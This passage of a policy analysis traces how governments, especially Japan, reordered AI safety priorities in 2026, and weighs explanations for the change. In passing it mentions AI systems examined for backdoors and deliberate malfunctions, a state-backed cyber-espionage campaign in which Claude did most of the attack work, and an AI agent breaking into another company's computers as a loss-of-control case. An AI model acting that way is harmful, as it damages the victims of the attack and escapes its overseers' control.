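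The administration soon changed its mind (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 12 October 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. They also note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier" in September, the same month as the White House request. A company can therefore sympathise with the safety camp and still leave a safety institute without access.

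The Americans had already restricted foreign access in June, when they temporarily imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kelly describes the effect as essentially a ban on foreign users. A literal ban would have included allied institutes, but governments can make exceptions for one another, and no public evidence settles whether any institute had to stop testing. The National (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing advanced models. He wanted to keep friendly countries from being "attacked or compromised". Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was also deciding which companies could use new models.

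Given these episodes, the Network seems a weak way to spread expertise on the most dangerous models. Britain coordinates it and the United States is a member, yet membership did not protect British access. The other members mostly have to learn from models that are already public.

### Japan from December 2025 to November 2026

Japan is a useful case because its government published documents at several stages as its priorities changed. In March 2026 its institute still defined AI safety as fairness, privacy, security and transparency. By November, Japan had signed a declaration on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and loss of control.

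The change began before March and outside the Japanese institute. On 19 December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party called for urgent action to strengthen the institute. It wanted the government to use the British institute as a benchmark, and it wanted foreign developers to submit frontier models to the Japanese institute for testing before release. It also called for better evaluation of cyber risks, because attackers had begun to use AI. The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, "on a par with Britain".

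On 7 April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office reported that the country's AI safety institute could not yet make its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations. The institute also had not examined AI systems for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions from the standpoint of national security. Officials blamed a shortage of people and money, and wrote that as a result the institute had produced only guides for companies. Japan's narrow programme looked like a preference for product quality, but it was partly due to the limits of what about 30 people could do.

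The Cabinet Office then sorted other countries' approaches into three groups:

- Britain and the United States build up their own ability to evaluate models, so that AI's progress doesn't surprise them.
- The EU, with France, relies on law and market rules.
- Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on practical guidance, open-source tools and researchers outside government.

Japanese officials were choosing between national approaches and meant to take the best of each. They discussed the Network mainly as a way to exchange information on incidents, share good practice and help developing countries. They planned to test frontier models for misuse, and their roadmap to fiscal 2028 included evaluations of whether AI helps to make chemical or biological weapons. The same line of the roadmap covered deepfakes and copyright infringement.

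The officials supported their case with incidents, citing Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign from September 2025. In that account, a group backed by the Chinese state used Claude to carry out most stages of an attack, and people did only 10 to 20% of the work. Since the campaign took place in 2025, the events of 2026 can't be the whole reason for Japan's change, but they sped it up. The government's June draft plan gave more weight to cyberattacks, citing newer models such as Claude Mythos, and in October the institute published its own tests of attack code.

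Loss of control is harder to explain than misuse, because the Cabinet Office did not include it in the evaluations it planned in April. Officials described the British-led Alignment Project in an annex but proposed nothing similar, even though their roadmap included the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The outline for a revised AI law, which a government working group discussed nine days after the Paris meeting, also concentrated on cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism.

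Japan's signature in Paris therefore looks like a diplomatic commitment that the institute's programme does not yet reflect. Japan had already signed a warning about problems of control in 2023, at Bletchley Park, before the Network existed. The Paris text restated that concern more explicitly.

### The explanation that fits best

New capabilities and incidents best explain why governments acted when they did. The leaders said so in September, Japan's officials had said so in April, and countries inside and outside the Network acted within the same few months. This explanation also accounts for why Japan's institute addressed hacking first.

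The fourth explanation doesn't account for the wording. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, a minister could treat it as a crime, a software fault or negligence by the developer. Calling it a problem of misalignment or loss of control requires an idea that the safety camp had been promoting for years. Summits and laws had introduced officials to that idea well before 2026, through the Bletchley Declaration and then the EU's safety code of July 2025. So the third explanation best accounts for what governments wrote, and the fourth for when they wrote it.

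The fourth explanation, that events forced these priorities on everyone, is also overstated. American officials saw the same incidents and responded by restricting access to models and protecting their own systems. They treated the danger mainly as misuse and did not sign either statement.

There is less support for the idea that the Network diluted its members' priorities. Its joint texts are milder than the Bletchley Declaration, but Britain continued its research on control while coordinating the Network, and Japan became more concerned with frontier risks while it was a member. The mild wording of the joint texts doesn't seem to have weakened members' priorities at home.

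The idea that the Network spread the priorities has the least public evidence. The Network may still have made those priorities easier to act on, since Japan's testers had practised methods with British and Singaporean colleagues before running their cyber tests alone. Members may also have exchanged warnings in private, in which case the public record would understate the Network's influence.

The Japanese case can't rule this out. It shows the order in which officials published things, but not who persuaded whom, and nobody can observe what Japan would have done without the Network. Japan also changed more than most countries, so this single case may exaggerate the effect of incidents. South Korea had a safety law for frontier models in force by January 2026, before most of the year's alarms.

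The Network's planned guidance on AI agents could provide a better test of whether the Network spreads catastrophic-risk priorities. If institutes with no programme on loss of control start measuring that risk soon after the guidance appears, using the methods the guidance recommends, the case that it does will be much stronger.
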